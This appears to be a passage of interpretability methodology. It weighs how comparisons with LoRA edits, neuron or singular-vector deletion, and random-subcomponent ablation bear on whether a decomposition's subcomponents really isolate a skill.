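Doing worse than a LoRA would be stronger evidence against a subcomponent being a real mechanism if the LoRA had very little training data. A subcomponent that really isolates a skill should give the editor an advantage, because the read and write directions are already known. If a LoRA trained on a handful of examples had fewer side effects on a wide range of text than deleting the subcomponent, those directions would seem to contain little useful information about the skill.

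It would be more damaging if deleting neurons or singular vectors removed CSS more cleanly than deleting subcomponents did, because deleting these parts requires no further training and can't add a corrective signal. The simpler split would then probably be closer to how the network organises that skill. But the result could also arise because the decomposition missed a duplicate of the mechanism, or because the experimenter deleted only some of the mechanism's subcomponents. Repeating the test with new decompositions and larger groups of subcomponents would help tell these explanations apart.

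The claim would be weakest if deleting randomly chosen subcomponents of similar size and activity worked just as well. The result would then give no evidence that the chosen subcomponents had any special connection to the skill, even if deleting them removed it completely.
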